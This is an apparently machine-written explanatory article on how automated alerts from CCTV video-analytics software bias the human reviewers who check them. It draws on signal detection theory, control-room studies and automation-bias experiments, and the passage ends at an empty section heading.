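# How machine alerts bias human reviewers of camera footage

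## How people and software judge suspicion in camera footage

Video analytics is software that searches camera footage for objects, people or events and notifies a person when it finds one. Police forces, railways and town councils use it because they own far more cameras than their staff can watch. SNCF, the French state railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the Comité d'évaluation's official assessment of a French trial that began before the 2024 Olympic Games and continued after them. An *alert* is the notification the software sends. The *reviewer* is the person who looks at the alerted footage and either dismisses it or passes it on. The *shortlist* is the set of clips or camera views that the software selects for review.

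A reviewer who opens an alert already knows the software's conclusion. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for when people rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants instead of checking for themselves. In *anchoring*, a related effect, a first value or verdict influences a later judgement because people adjust too little from it. Either could affect someone looking at grainy footage of a man beside a parked car. Few experiments have tested this with suspicion labels on surveillance video. Much of the evidence comes from people comparing faces or searching luggage X-rays with a computer's help, and it may or may not apply to camera footage.

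### From camera to decision

Software can flag a rucksack left on a station platform by applying a rule to the camera footage. In each frame, a detection model trained on labelled pictures draws boxes around the things it classifies as people and bags, and a tracking step links the boxes from one frame to the next. The rule might trigger an alert when a bag has stayed still for sixty seconds and no person has stood within three metres of it. La Quadrature du Net (2024), a French digital-rights group, quotes an SNCF presentation in a complaint to the data protection authority. The presentation lists as one aim sending video staff a real-time alert when somebody abandons a bag.

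Other systems have no written rule. Instead, a model scores each clip for, say, "fight" or "fall". The difference is smaller than it seems, because even the sixty-second rule depends on a model's score for "this is a bag". Someone has to choose a threshold, and any clip that scores above it produces an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alerts. The settings also depend on the camera and the scene, and the French committee described calibration as crucial to the system's effectiveness.

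The alert then appears on a screen. It may consist of an event name ("abandoned object"), the camera and time, a box around the bag, a score, and a still or a short clip. The box only shows the reviewer where to look, while the event name is already a conclusion. A still of the bag leaves out the man who put it down and walked six metres to the coffee stall, but a clip that starts early enough includes him. Some systems don't show the reason for an alert, which the Comité d'évaluation listed among the features that affected performance in the French trial.

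The reviewer then has a few seconds to decide whether to dismiss the alert, keep watching, or pass it on to a supervisor, a patrol or the police. The French committee describes the software as an aid to decision-making, never a substitute for the human. But if the reviewer would have passed on anything with a red box around it, the software has in effect made the decision.

The same products often also work on recorded footage. Local police in the Belgian towns of Kortrijk, Kuurne and Lendelede have used a system from the company BriefCam since 2019, mainly for investigations. An officer can search for a person with a backpack and a blue coat, for example, and the software finds the matching clips. La Quadrature du Net (2025) reports that live alerts were another aim.

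Alerts differ in what the reviewer has to judge. The simplest concern defined events, such as a person inside a fence, a vehicle in a forbidden zone, a crowd above a set density or a bag without an owner. A reviewer can usually tell from the picture whether the event happened, but not why it matters. The French committee says the software picks out situations which, in the experience of the police, deserve particular attention. CNCDH's *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from France's human rights commission, refers to events liable to present a risk to public safety. So people decided what was suspicious when they drew up the list of events, and the software only detects what is on it.

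A reviewer who gets a weapon alert has to decide what an object is, such as a pistol or a phone. There is a right answer, but a few dozen pixels may not be enough to determine it. Adiarte, Carbon and colleagues (2025), in *The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, report that automated weapon detection still performs inconsistently with small or partly hidden objects, with several weapons at once, and in varied and complex settings. Reviewers will struggle in those cases too.

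Alerts for unusual behaviour come from a model that learns what normally happens in a scene and scores how far a new clip departs from it. This is attractive because nobody has to specify the events in advance. But unusual behaviour is not necessarily suspicious, and presenting it as an alert encourages the reviewer to see it that way.

A face-match alert means that software has found a resemblance between a face in the footage and one in a set of reference photographs, typically with a similarity score. The reviewer must decide whether the two pictures show the same person. This question also has a right answer, but finding it can take much more than the footage. *Identification from CCTV* (Davis, Forrest and colleagues, 2018) describes 143 London police staff who identified suspects from closed-circuit television (CCTV) images. They made over 9,500 identifications between May 2013 and October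 2015, and more than half of the suspects faced charges once officers had secured additional evidence. The paper notes, however, that it is not always possible to establish whether a suspect was guilty.

### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose a station's cameras produce 10,000 clips in a day, and 30 of them show a truly abandoned bag. The software sends 100 alerts, and 20 of them are correct. Its *recall*, the share of real events for which it sends an alert, is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Its *precision*, the share of alerts that are correct, is 20 out of 100, or 20%.

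*Prevalence* is the share of all reviewed items that are real events. Someone who watched all 10,000 clips would face a prevalence of 0.3%. A reviewer who sees only the shortlist faces a prevalence of 20%, which is the same as the shortlist's precision. She should therefore take each clip more seriously than someone watching raw footage would, and doing so isn't bias. She shows automation bias when she trusts an alert more than its 20% chance of being correct justifies.

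Say she passes on 35 of the 100 alerts, 15 of them correct. The four possible outcomes are then:

| | Bag truly abandoned | Bag not abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer passes the alert on | Hit: 15 | False alarm: 20 |
| Reviewer dismisses the alert | Miss: 5 | Correct dismissal: 60 |

Her hit rate is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her false-alarm rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. Both rates depend on her sensitivity and her criterion, which signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, measures separately. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a reviewer tells real events from harmless ones. It equals the hit rate's position on a standard normal curve minus the false-alarm rate's position, which here is about 1.35. The *criterion* is how much evidence a reviewer needs before calling something suspicious. A colleague with a 90% hit rate and a 47% false-alarm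 rate also has a d′ of about 1.35, so he tells real events from harmless ones as well as she does, but he needs less evidence to call something suspicious.

An alert could change a reviewer's sensitivity or her criterion. A box that draws her eye to a small bag in a dark corner might raise her sensitivity. A label that makes her more willing to say yes would loosen her criterion, which would increase both hits and false alarms. Someone who counted only the hits would mistake the looser criterion for higher sensitivity.

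The 20 false alarms in the table are *commission errors*, because she accepted a wrong alert. The table doesn't include *omission errors*. The software raised no alert for ten of the abandoned bags, and if staff miss one of them because nothing appeared on the screen, that is an omission error. Omission errors are harder to count because somebody would have to search the footage that triggered no alert. The French committee noted this practical difficulty in measuring what its systems had missed.

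A correct alert can also be useless. If the software reports a person on the railway tracks who is a maintenance worker on shift, the alert is correct, but nobody needs to do anything. A *relevant alert* is correct and also calls for a response. Engineers count the alert about the maintenance worker as a success when they compute precision, though control room staff may well consider it a nuisance. The committee found the line between true and false positives hard to draw in places, and cases like this show why.

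The *vigilance decrement* is the fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events, and it is one of the main arguments for giving people a shortlist. An *independent first judgement* is a verdict that the reviewer records before seeing the software's conclusion. It matters for practice and also for measurement, because without one nobody can tell whether a reviewer independently agreed with the alert or merely went along with it.

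### What operators do without alerts

Alerts affect a judgement that people were already making, so it helps to know how good that judgement was. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, studied it using real video without software prompts. They took one-minute clips from ten of Manchester City Council's street cameras, which covered places such as a car park at night, a nightclub entrance, a cash machine and some bus stops. Thirty-three students watched 40 clips, and eleven operators from the council's control room watched those 40 and another 40. Everyone pushed a joystick forward as the scene came to look more suspicious, while a head-mounted tracker recorded where they were looking.

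On the shared clips, operators and students gave about the same average level of suspicion, but the operators' ratings at any given moment were closer together. The operators' gaze positions were also closer together, with a spread of 18.8% of the display compared with 22.0% for students. Operators also spent longer stretches looking at the same part of the picture as one another.

The study also found that suspicion ratings tended to rise shortly after observers' gazes converged on one spot. To estimate the delay, the researchers shifted the gaze record along the rating record in steps of ten milliseconds until the two fitted best, which happened at 580 milliseconds for students and 2,180 for operators. On the 40 clips that both groups saw, the operators' delay was 1,130 milliseconds, still about twice the students'. These estimates are uncertain because the underlying correlations were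 tiny (−0.10 for students, −0.07 for operators) and the operators' delay nearly halved when the set of clips changed.

Howard and colleagues suggest that trained operators may be slower because they look at the right place early but then wait for more evidence to avoid false alarms. The University of Bristol's press release, *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, put that explanation in its headline. It is a reasonable guess, but the experiment could not test it because nobody had marked which clips contained a real incident, so false alarms could not be counted. If the guess is right, an alert that names the event at the start of the clip arrives before the evidence an experienced operator would have waited for.

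Agreement doesn't show accuracy either, because eleven people who watch the same streets from one control room could learn to look at the same things and make the same mistakes.

Operators have not done well in studies that have something like a right answer. Marchment and Gill (2023), in *How robust is the evidence base for the human ability to recognise suspicious activity*, reviewed the literature for CREST, a British research centre on security threats funded by the Home Office and the intelligence agencies. They screened 7,033 studies and kept 11. Seven compared experienced CCTV operators with other people, two dealt with context, one with stressors and one with training. They report that experts and novices did not differ significantly and that accuracy was around chance level.

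*Predicting when a crime is about to take place on CCTV* (Jarrett, 2010) describes an experiment by Dawn Grant and David Williams in which 12 operators and 12 untrained people watched 24 real 15-second clips. Half of the clips stopped just before a crime such as an assault or vandalism. Operators predicted correctly 55.5% of the time and novices 46.5%. Neither the operators' margin over guessing nor the gap between the groups was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the groups are equally accurate, because a sample this small could easily miss a real nine-point advantage.

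A larger experiment by Crundall and Eyre-Jackson did find a difference. They showed ten short clips of real footage to 30 police officers and 30 members of the public, and the officers were right more often, 55.7% against 49.6%. That is an advantage of about six points, and the officers were still wrong on more than four judgements in ten. Adiarte and colleagues included four studies from 14,812 records, and they report that this was the only one in which police clearly did better than lay people. CREST's own reading list includes the experiment, so "no significant differences" is a bit too sweeping as a summary.

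The remaining studies in that review used staged video, where the researchers knew who was hiding what. In work led by Sweet, officers and students did slightly better than chance at spotting a concealed handgun, but performed at chance when judging which of two people carried an unstable device in a backpack. In another experiment, officers did worse than students at telling people hiding a handkerchief from people hiding nothing.

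Context seems to help observers more than experience does, though the evidence is thin. In Grant and Williams's experiment, people predicted better when they watched the faces of those standing alone and the bodies of those in a group. Jarrett reports the researchers' explanation that a lone person's stare can betray a plan, while posture and distance can show that a conversation is turning into a fight. People whose spoken comments correctly identified who belonged with whom also tended to predict well. Marchment and Gill report that familiarity with an area may improve detection, and that observers told innocent people from hostile ones more accurately when those people had encountered security cues along the way. A difficulty in all of this is that observers usually do not know how the person they are watching normally behaves, so they have nothing to compare the behaviour with.

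The missing sound may also matter. Marchment and Gill cite a large meta-analysis of lie detection by Bond and DePaulo, in which observers who could only hear the speaker judged 63% of cases correctly and those who could only see the speaker 52%. Lying in an interview is different from loitering with intent, but street camera operators generally have only the picture to judge from.

### Whom operators chose to watch

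Participants in laboratory studies are given a clip to watch, whereas control room operators must first choose what to watch. The best-known record of how operators chose, before software took over part of the job, is *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, for which Norris and Armstrong observed three British control rooms between May 1995 and April 1996. Over 592 hours, they shadowed 25 operators and logged 888 "targeted surveillances". These were cases in which an operator followed a person or group for more than a minute, or in which someone outside the room, such as the police or a store detective, had prompted the watching.

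Men made up 93% of the targets, teenagers 39% and black people 31%. The researchers estimated that operators targeted black people 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as their share of the population would predict. Statewatch's *UK*, a summary of the work, gives the higher figure for an affluent county town and the lower one for a poor inner-city borough. McCahill found a similar bias towards targeting young people at two shopping malls in a northern English city, where 88% of the people operators targeted were in their teens or twenties.

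Crime was the recorded reason for 30% of targeted surveillances and disorder for 22%, while 36% had "no obvious reason". No obvious reason was recorded for 65% of the teenagers targeted but 21% of people over 30, and for 68% of black people but 35% of white people. Behaviour was the basis for suspicion in only about a quarter of cases. Operators relied on working rules that treated a raised hood, a baseball cap, a way of walking, or being in the wrong place at the wrong hour as suspicious. Norris and Armstrong add in *The suspicious eye* that running and loitering drew attention but rarely led to any crime. People who looked lost or suddenly turned back also drew attention.

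*Surveillance, Order and Social Control* (Norris, 1997) records only 45 occasions on which police or others went to the scene, and 12 incidents that ended in an arrest, most of them fights. Black people made up 32% of targets but 9% of those arrested, and teenagers made up 39% of targets but 18% of those arrested. Norris and Armstrong treat this mismatch as evidence that operators suspected the wrong people. A mismatch in this direction is plausible, but the arrest percentages come from just those 12 incidents, and the sites differed. In the inner-city control room, the police officer who set up the scheme told staff to concentrate on black youths. That room produced three deployments and no arrests, which Norris attributes partly to its poor working relationship with the police. Some of the mismatch therefore probably reflects that relationship rather than anything about the people on the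 room's screens.

Operators without software already had strong and unequal expectations about whom to watch, so alerts should not be compared with an imagined neutral observer. An alert for a fence or a bag might draw attention away from hoods and haircuts. *Unblinking Eyes*, an essay on the ethics of automating surveillance, nonetheless argues that automation can embed its own prejudice, often unintentionally. The essay favours partial automation, in which software alerts a human operator. The case for that arrangement depends on the operator being able to catch the software's mistakes.

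### When nobody has the right answer

A mistake can be caught only if there is a fact to check the judgment against, and for suspicion there often isn't one that anybody agrees on. Howard and colleagues say that even for trained operators, no rating of suspiciousness can be objectively correct. Different people judge the same man loitering in the same car park differently, and earlier research with the same task found that the viewer's mood changes the judgment.

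Researchers work around this with substitute measures. Howard's team measured agreement, which doesn't show who is right. Grant and Williams compared observers' judgments with what happened next. An observer can reason well and still be marked wrong on this test, because a clip can look suspicious and end in nothing, or look innocent until someone throws a punch. With staged footage, researchers know who is hiding the gun, but the actors face no real danger of arrest. Arrests depend on the police as much as on the suspect. In the three control rooms of the 1990s, tape from 21 incidents probably held enough evidence to justify an arrest, and police made arrests in 12.

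Automation bias is hard to measure here because, without an answer key, researchers cannot sort reviewers' decisions into hits and false alarms. If reviewers forward more clips once the software has labelled them "suspicious", researchers can show that the label influenced them but not that it led them into error. They also cannot calculate d′ or identify which acceptances were commission errors. Experiments with a definite answer, such as whether a bag contains a knife or two photographs show the same face, avoid the problem by asking a different question.

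Reviewers can easily confuse an event with its meaning when they check an alert. Suppose a system sends a "loitering" alert whenever someone stays in one spot for ten minutes, and it correctly flags a woman who did. The reviewer sees that the clip matches the alert and may feel they have confirmed a suspicion, but they have confirmed only how long she stood there. They still don't know whether she is waiting for a lift or choosing a car to steal.

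Suspicion is also hard to dislodge when there is no known correct answer to check it against. One of Norris and Armstrong's field notes describes an operator who saw four boys, aged between 10 and 12, confer in a shopping precinct and go into a toy shop. He decided that they had planned a theft and trained a camera on the door. Six minutes later they came out slowly, with nothing. He zoomed in to look for bulges under their T-shirts and found none, and he and a colleague followed them on camera until they disappeared into a department store. "They're definitely up to no good," he said. He had formed the suspicion himself, without any prompt from software, and nothing he saw on the screen changed his mind.

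An alert could supply that first verdict instead, and seem more authoritative than an operator's hunch. Norris found that suspicion rarely had a concrete, objective basis, which made it difficult for operators to explain to a police officer why anyone should intervene. A label with a score gives them something to cite. This is an inference from how control rooms worked before the software arrived, and it needs testing. But it suggests that a vague label such as "suspicious behaviour" may influence a reviewer more than "abandoned bag" does. A bag's owner may return within minutes and prove the alert wrong, but when a person who looked suspicious walks out of shot, the reviewer usually never learns what he was doing.

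## How a prior alert changes the reviewer's judgement

An alert is evidence, so it ought to change what a reviewer thinks of a clip. Whether it has changed her mind too much depends on how good the evidence is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the right amount. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often an alert appears on real events than on harmless clips. Suppose 1 clip in 1,000 of raw footage shows something that calls for a response, so the odds are 1 to 999. Suppose also that 21 in 270 clips with an alert show such an event, a figure from the French trial that the Comité d'évaluation assessed. The odds are then 21 to 249, or about 1 to 12. These odds are about 84 times higher than for raw footage, so the likelihood ratio is about 84.

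So this alert is strong evidence, but more than nine in ten of the 270 clips need no response. A reviewer who watches them all day may well decide that the system is poor.

### How far the criterion should move

Signal detection theory expresses the criterion as a number, β (beta). It is the likelihood ratio that the picture itself must reach before the reviewer passes the clip on. If her β is 10, she needs to see something ten times as likely in a real event as in a harmless clip. The best setting is

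β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where p is the probability that the clip is real before she looks at it. The reasoning is that she should pass a clip on when the chance that it is real, times the cost of missing it, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, times the cost of acting for nothing.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the best β is 999 for raw footage and about 12 for clips with an alert. This is the same 84-fold difference, and it holds whatever the relative harm of the two mistakes, as long as that is the same in both settings. The relative harm does change the values themselves. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, they drop to about 50 and 0.6. With a β below 1, the reviewer should forward some clips that look slightly more like a harmless event than a real one. This is the correct decision, even though a supervisor might accuse her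 of rubber-stamping the alerts.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) gives the equal-costs version of this formula as part of the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. In that model the software decides first, and the person then applies a lenient criterion after an alert and a strict one otherwise. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applied signal detection theory to factories, flight decks and power-station control rooms, where an automated monitor alerts a human one.

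Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, see it as one advantage of signal detection theory that the same measures apply to a person, a machine or the two together. But the usual form of the theory requires every event to be either a signal or not, which works for a person inside a fence and much less well for "suspicious behaviour". Their fuzzy version lets an event count as a signal to some degree, though somebody still has to decide the degree.

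### When a shift counts as bias

An alert biases a reviewer when it shifts her criterion for escalating a clip further than the alert's reliability warrants. This is hard to measure in a control room, because clips with alerts look different from clips without them. If staff escalate 40% of clips with alerts and 2% of clips without, most of the gap may come from differences in the footage.

Researchers can remove that problem by assigning the labels at random. A random label appears as often on harmless clips as on clips of real incidents, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and reviewers should not adjust their verdicts because of it. Clips with and without the label are also alike on average, so any difference in the verdicts must come from the label. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) gave faces random match scores for this reason in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated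 Facial Recognition Searches*.

Random labels show cleanly how much influence a label has, but not all of that influence is irrational. Participants don't know the labels are random, and it is reasonable to give some weight to a score they believe comes from a good system. A stricter test would tell participants how reliable the software is, or let them learn it from experience, and compare the shift in their judgements with the shift the formula recommends.

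In experiments of that stricter kind, people have usually shifted too little. Bartlett and McCarley cite three earlier studies with this result. In their own experiments, people judged whether a speckled image contained more blue or more orange. The task was difficult because each pixel had only a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. Participants were also shown the answer of an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. If blue and orange images are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, the best β after that aid reports a signal is 0.07/0.93, or about 0.08. A person should then overrule the aid only on very clear evidence. Participants using the aid performed well below the ideal, and their results were closest to those of the two least efficient of the seven strategies the researchers modelled.

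One of the seven strategies was a coin flip, in which a person who disagrees with the aid accepts its answer half the time. *Measuring the efficiency of automation aided performance* (2022) reports that people in a simulated baggage-screening task performed most like a model of this strategy, which was the worst it considered. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* found that people became better at telling the two kinds of item apart when the aid was right 85% or 96% of the time, but not when it was right 60% of the time. Yet they made nearly ideal use of the 60% aid, which deserved little weight anyway, and much less efficient use of the 96% aid.

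These results count against the simple idea that people trust machines too much across the board, but they are compatible with many commission errors. Someone who settles disagreements with the machine by coin flip ignores half of the good advice she needed and accepts half of the wrong alerts she would have rejected on her own. A reviewer who did this with the 270 alerts would forward at least half of the 249 that call for no response. Because the laboratory aids were right most of the time, unlike alerts such as these, underuse in the laboratory may be a poor guide to what happens in a control room.

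### Where the idea of automation bias came from

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (2009), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues trace the term "automation bias" to a study by Mosier and colleagues of pilots in a simulated flight. The pilots made both commission and omission errors. Skitka and colleagues then found both kinds of error among students doing simulated monitoring tasks. The researchers told the students that the automated aid was not completely reliable but that all the other instruments were. Many students still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it, and those with an imperfect aid were more likely to make errors than those with no aid.

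This is better evidence of bias than a random label can provide, because the students could see the right answer on a perfect gauge and had every reason to believe it. A reviewer of camera footage has only a few seconds of grainy video, so it may be reasonable for her to give the alert more weight than the students should have.

Skitka's team attributed the errors to complacency or reduced vigilance. Alberdi and colleagues make a good case that this is too simple. They had studied radiologists who read mammograms with software that marks possible cancers. The software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases, so an average could easily hide the harm. The harm also appeared among readers who said they mistrusted the tool, which is hard to explain by complacency. The review cites Wickens and Dixon for another explanation, that operators may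 know a tool is unreliable and depend on it anyway because they need their attention for something else.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combined research that had treated complacency and automation bias separately. They explain both through attention, and report that complacency arises when several tasks compete for it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish the two by type of failure, linking automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. They also examine the first failure after a long period of reliable automation. The distinction is useful for camera review because a reviewer could check every alert carefully and still never look at the footage that produced none.

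None of this explains what happens between the appearance of a red box and the reviewer's verdict. There are at least four possibilities.

### The alert directs where she looks

When a clip opens with a box around a bag, the reviewer spends her few seconds looking at the bag and the space around it, and bases her decision on what she sees there. This helps if the box is in the right place. But if the bag is harmless and somebody is climbing a fence at the edge of the frame, she may miss the climber.

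The event name also narrows her search. *See no evil*, a review of the psychology of CCTV work by Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues, suggests that an operator with no specific target may hold several in mind, such as pickpocketing, loitering and escalating arguments. An alert for "abandoned bag" replaces that list with a single item. Hodgetts and colleagues also point out that some threats are not among the events the operator prepared for.

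Alberdi and colleagues describe an effect they call "reduced search", which can occur even if the reviewer doesn't trust the software. A more sensitive tool usually produces more false prompts, and radiologists spend time working out why each prompt is there, which leaves less time to examine the rest of the image. A reviewer with a queue of 270 alerts could therefore miss something in a clip the software had correctly flagged, because she had used up her time on the ten false alerts before it.

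### The alert lowers her criterion

In this case, the picture looks the same to the reviewer as it would have without an alert, but she accepts weaker evidence. She passes the blurred shape on because she already thinks a bag is likely. Up to a point, this is correct according to the formula.

The criterion can move the other way when the software raises no alert. Alberdi and colleagues describe a radiologist who sees a moderately suspicious feature and, without the software, would recall the patient to be safe, but who now waits to see whether a prompt appears before deciding. The software's designers intended the prompts only to draw attention, and the written procedure forbade readers from treating the absence of a prompt as a reason to cancel a recall. A reader who waits before deciding breaks no rule, and she may not notice that she has become less cautious. A control room operator who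 sees an odd scene without an alert could do the same.

### The alert changes what she sees in an ambiguous movement

A prior alert can change what a reviewer sees in the footage, and so the evidence she judges from. When a man reaches into his jacket, for example, she may see him draw something if the clip is labelled "weapon", but see him look for his phone if there is no label. She may still feel that she has checked the footage carefully.

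Behaviour in surveillance footage can often be read in more than one way, which leaves room for a prior alert to sway the reviewer. Hodgetts and colleagues note that a single criterion is rarely enough to identify suspicious activity. Looking around seems natural in a big shopping centre but odd in a queue at airport security, and it usually becomes suspicious only in combination with something else, such as staring at the cameras. Once an alert has labelled the behaviour, the reviewer can choose the reading that fits the label. This effect should be largest when the footage is least clear. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies of fingerprints, bitemarks and polygraph charts in which outside information influenced examiners more on difficult items than on easy ones. However, examiners can study those static records at leisure, and the effect could be stronger or weaker for street footage of moving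 people.

Experience may not correct the habit. In an experiment by Chapman and Chapman, which Tversky and Kahneman (1974) describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, participants saw drawings by imaginary mental patients and each patient's diagnosis. They greatly overestimated how often suspiciousness went with drawings of peculiar eyes, because the two seem to belong together. They still saw the link when the true correlation was negative. A reviewer who sees hundreds of "suspicious behaviour" labels, and rarely learns whether they were correct, could similarly come to believe that a certain way of walking is suspicious.

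### A score gives her a starting point

In the classic demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

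A reviewer who sees "87%" beside a clip might start at 87 and move down for each thing that looks innocent. Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a model's score usually contains some information, so only the pull beyond what the score justifies counts as bias. But reviewers can easily misjudge how informative the score is. A detection score of 87% does not mean an 87% chance that somebody needs to respond, and a system may give high scores to its alerts even when only 21 in 270 are relevant.

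The same article also reports that people overestimate the chance that several things will all be true, because they anchor on the chance of each one. Given the choice, a significant majority preferred to bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row, which had a 48% chance of happening, over a single draw with a 50% chance. An alert is likewise relevant only if several things are all true. Suppose the software is 90% sure that the object is a bag, the owner has really left in half of such cases, and three in ten of those call for a response. Although the screen shows the reviewer the 90%, the chance that the alert is relevant is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 13.5%.

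The evidence that scores do extra harm is mixed. Stewart and Kukucka's random scores changed how similar the faces looked to people but not whom they identified. Bartlett and McCarley found similar performance whether the aid gave only an answer or also showed how strong its evidence was. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019) also reports similar performance across formats, and concludes that a new format is unlikely to bring a dramatic improvement. The tasks were artificial and had an immediate right answer, and a score may matter more when a reviewer has to rate something as vague as suspicion. Still, hiding the score while leaving the event name on the screen might achieve very little.

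### Telling the four apart

The accounts predict different experimental results when reviewers see an alert. Some of these predictions follow directly from signal detection theory, and others are more tentative.

| What the alert does | Hits | False alarms | Response time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directs her gaze | Up if the box is in the right place, down if it isn't | Little change, or down | Shorter | Up, including when she has missed something outside the box |
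| Lowers her criterion | Up | Up | Shorter when she passes a clip on, longer when she dismisses it | Higher when she passes a clip on, lower when she dismisses it |
| Changes her reading of a movement | Up | Up, mainly on ambiguous clips | Shorter when the clip can fit the label | High even when she is wrong |
| Supplies an anchor | Up with high scores, down with low ones | Up with high scores, down with low ones | Little change | Rises and falls with the score |

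An experiment that records only yes-or-no answers can't show whether a label lowered the reviewer's criterion (the amount of evidence she requires) or changed what she saw in the footage. If the label makes every clip look slightly more threatening, the hits and false alarms will be the same as if she had required slightly less evidence. To distinguish the two, researchers could ask for a written description of what the man in the clip did with his hands, or withdraw the label and ask for a new verdict. A reviewer who had only lowered her criterion should return to the verdicts she gave before the label, while one who saw a weapon may still see it.

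The difference affects which remedies work. Telling reviewers how often the alerts are correct could fix a criterion that has shifted too far, but it would do little for a reviewer who has already seen the weapon and nothing for one who never looked at the fence.

### The 270 alerts, with and without a label

Invented rates for the same 270 alerts, of which 21 are relevant, show how a label can affect a reviewer's results when most alerts are irrelevant. If she watches the clips without labels, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, she passes on about 19 relevant clips and 50 irrelevant ones, so 27.5% of what she passes on is relevant. If a label raises her hit rate to 95% and her false-alarm rate to 40%, she passes on about 20 relevant clips and 100 irrelevant ones, and the relevant share falls to 16.7%.

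With the label, the reviewer flags one more relevant clip and raises about 50 more false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 47 times as bad as a false alarm, which might be true when the object is a bomb but surely isn't when it is a forgotten umbrella.

The label also makes her worse at telling relevant clips from irrelevant ones, lowering her sensitivity (d′) from 2.12 to 1.90. If it had only lowered her criterion, a 95% hit rate would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 32%, eight points below her actual rate. The drop in sensitivity could happen if the label changed how she read harmless but ambiguous clips and made little difference to the obvious ones.

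### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer's agreement with an alert is weaker evidence than a second, independent observation would be, because the reviewer and the software worked from the same pixels. Both can mistake a coat on a bench for a bag when the light is bad and a pillar half hides it.

Testing the same reviewer on ordinary footage would overstate her reliability on the shortlist, where the irrelevant clips resemble real events closely enough to set off an alert. Suppose she recognised 90% of real events in that test and raised a false alarm on only 2% of harmless clips. Her "yes" would then have a likelihood ratio of 45. If her errors were independent of the software's, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds of 21 to 249 by 45, and a clip they both flagged would have a 79% chance of being relevant. But her false-alarm rate on the shortlist's irrelevant clips is 20%, so the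 chance is 27.5% without the label's influence and 16.7% with it.

The same effect appears in d′. In the ideal model that Bartlett and McCarley used as a ceiling, the combined d′ of two independent observers is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values, so two observers with a d′ of 1.35 each would reach 1.91 together. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they can reach at most about 1.51, and if their errors are identical, the second observer adds nothing. Nobody seems to have a good figure for the correlation between the errors of analytics software and those of control room staff, so 0.6 is only an illustration.

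People don't naturally make this correction. Tversky and Kahneman report that consistent information makes people more confident, even though it is often consistent because it is redundant. In their example, people feel surer predicting the final average of a student whose first-year grades are all Bs than that of a student with a mixture of As and Cs. Redundancy therefore raises confidence while making predictions less accurate than independent information of the same quality would. An alert that matches the reviewer's own impression could reassure her in the same way.

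The reviewer can also count the alert twice, whatever the footage shows. Suppose she has learned from experience that about one in 13 of her clips needs a response. That figure already accounts for the alert, because every clip on the shortlist has one. If she then treats the red box as a further reason for concern, she uses the same evidence again. A score could help her identify which alerts are better than average, provided that higher scores go with more relevant clips.

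Judging the footage before seeing the software's label would protect the reviewer from its influence, but she and the software would still be working from the same poor picture. She can add information that the software never had, such as the view from a second camera, a report from somebody on the platform, or the knowledge that a maintenance crew is on the tracks tonight. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, describes the human check as a function of the input, the machine's verdict and the person's own expertise. It allows for overlap between what the person knows and what the machine received. The reviewer's agreement with the software is worth more when that overlap is smaller.

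## Experiments with automated alerts on video and X-ray images

Few researchers have tested automated alerts on surveillance footage. They mostly studied whether the software made the job easier or helped people find more events, so they learned less about how often people accept a wrong alert. The clearest evidence about wrong alerts comes from experiments with airport X-ray images, where the researchers know what is in every bag.

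### Confidence information and workload

Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013), in *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, simulated a system that works with a CCTV operator to detect and track people. They varied the system's accuracy, the complexity of the task, and what the system displayed about its confidence. The footage was real and unscripted, according to Hodgetts and colleagues.

The researchers measured how demanding people found the work, how much they relied on the system, and how well they did a secondary task at the same time, which indicates how much attention the main task left to spare. When the system gave reliable information about its confidence, workload fell significantly and people had more attention to spare. Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2009) had reported the same benefit in *Automatic Components of Integrated CCTV Surveillance Systems*, but found no evidence that a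 more accurate system reduced workload. Perhaps people save effort on good alerts only if they can tell which ones are good, or accuracy had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

A lower workload is hard to interpret, because an operator who accepts every alert without checking also has attention to spare. The experiment didn't measure how suspicious people in the footage looked to participants, so it can't show whether a high confidence value makes a harmless person seem more threatening. It does give some support to showing reliable confidence values.

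This kind of work remained unusual. Suss, Lafond and colleagues (2015) complained in *Don't overlook the human!* that developers of intelligent video surveillance largely ignored how automation would affect the operator.

### Red boxes on sixteen videos

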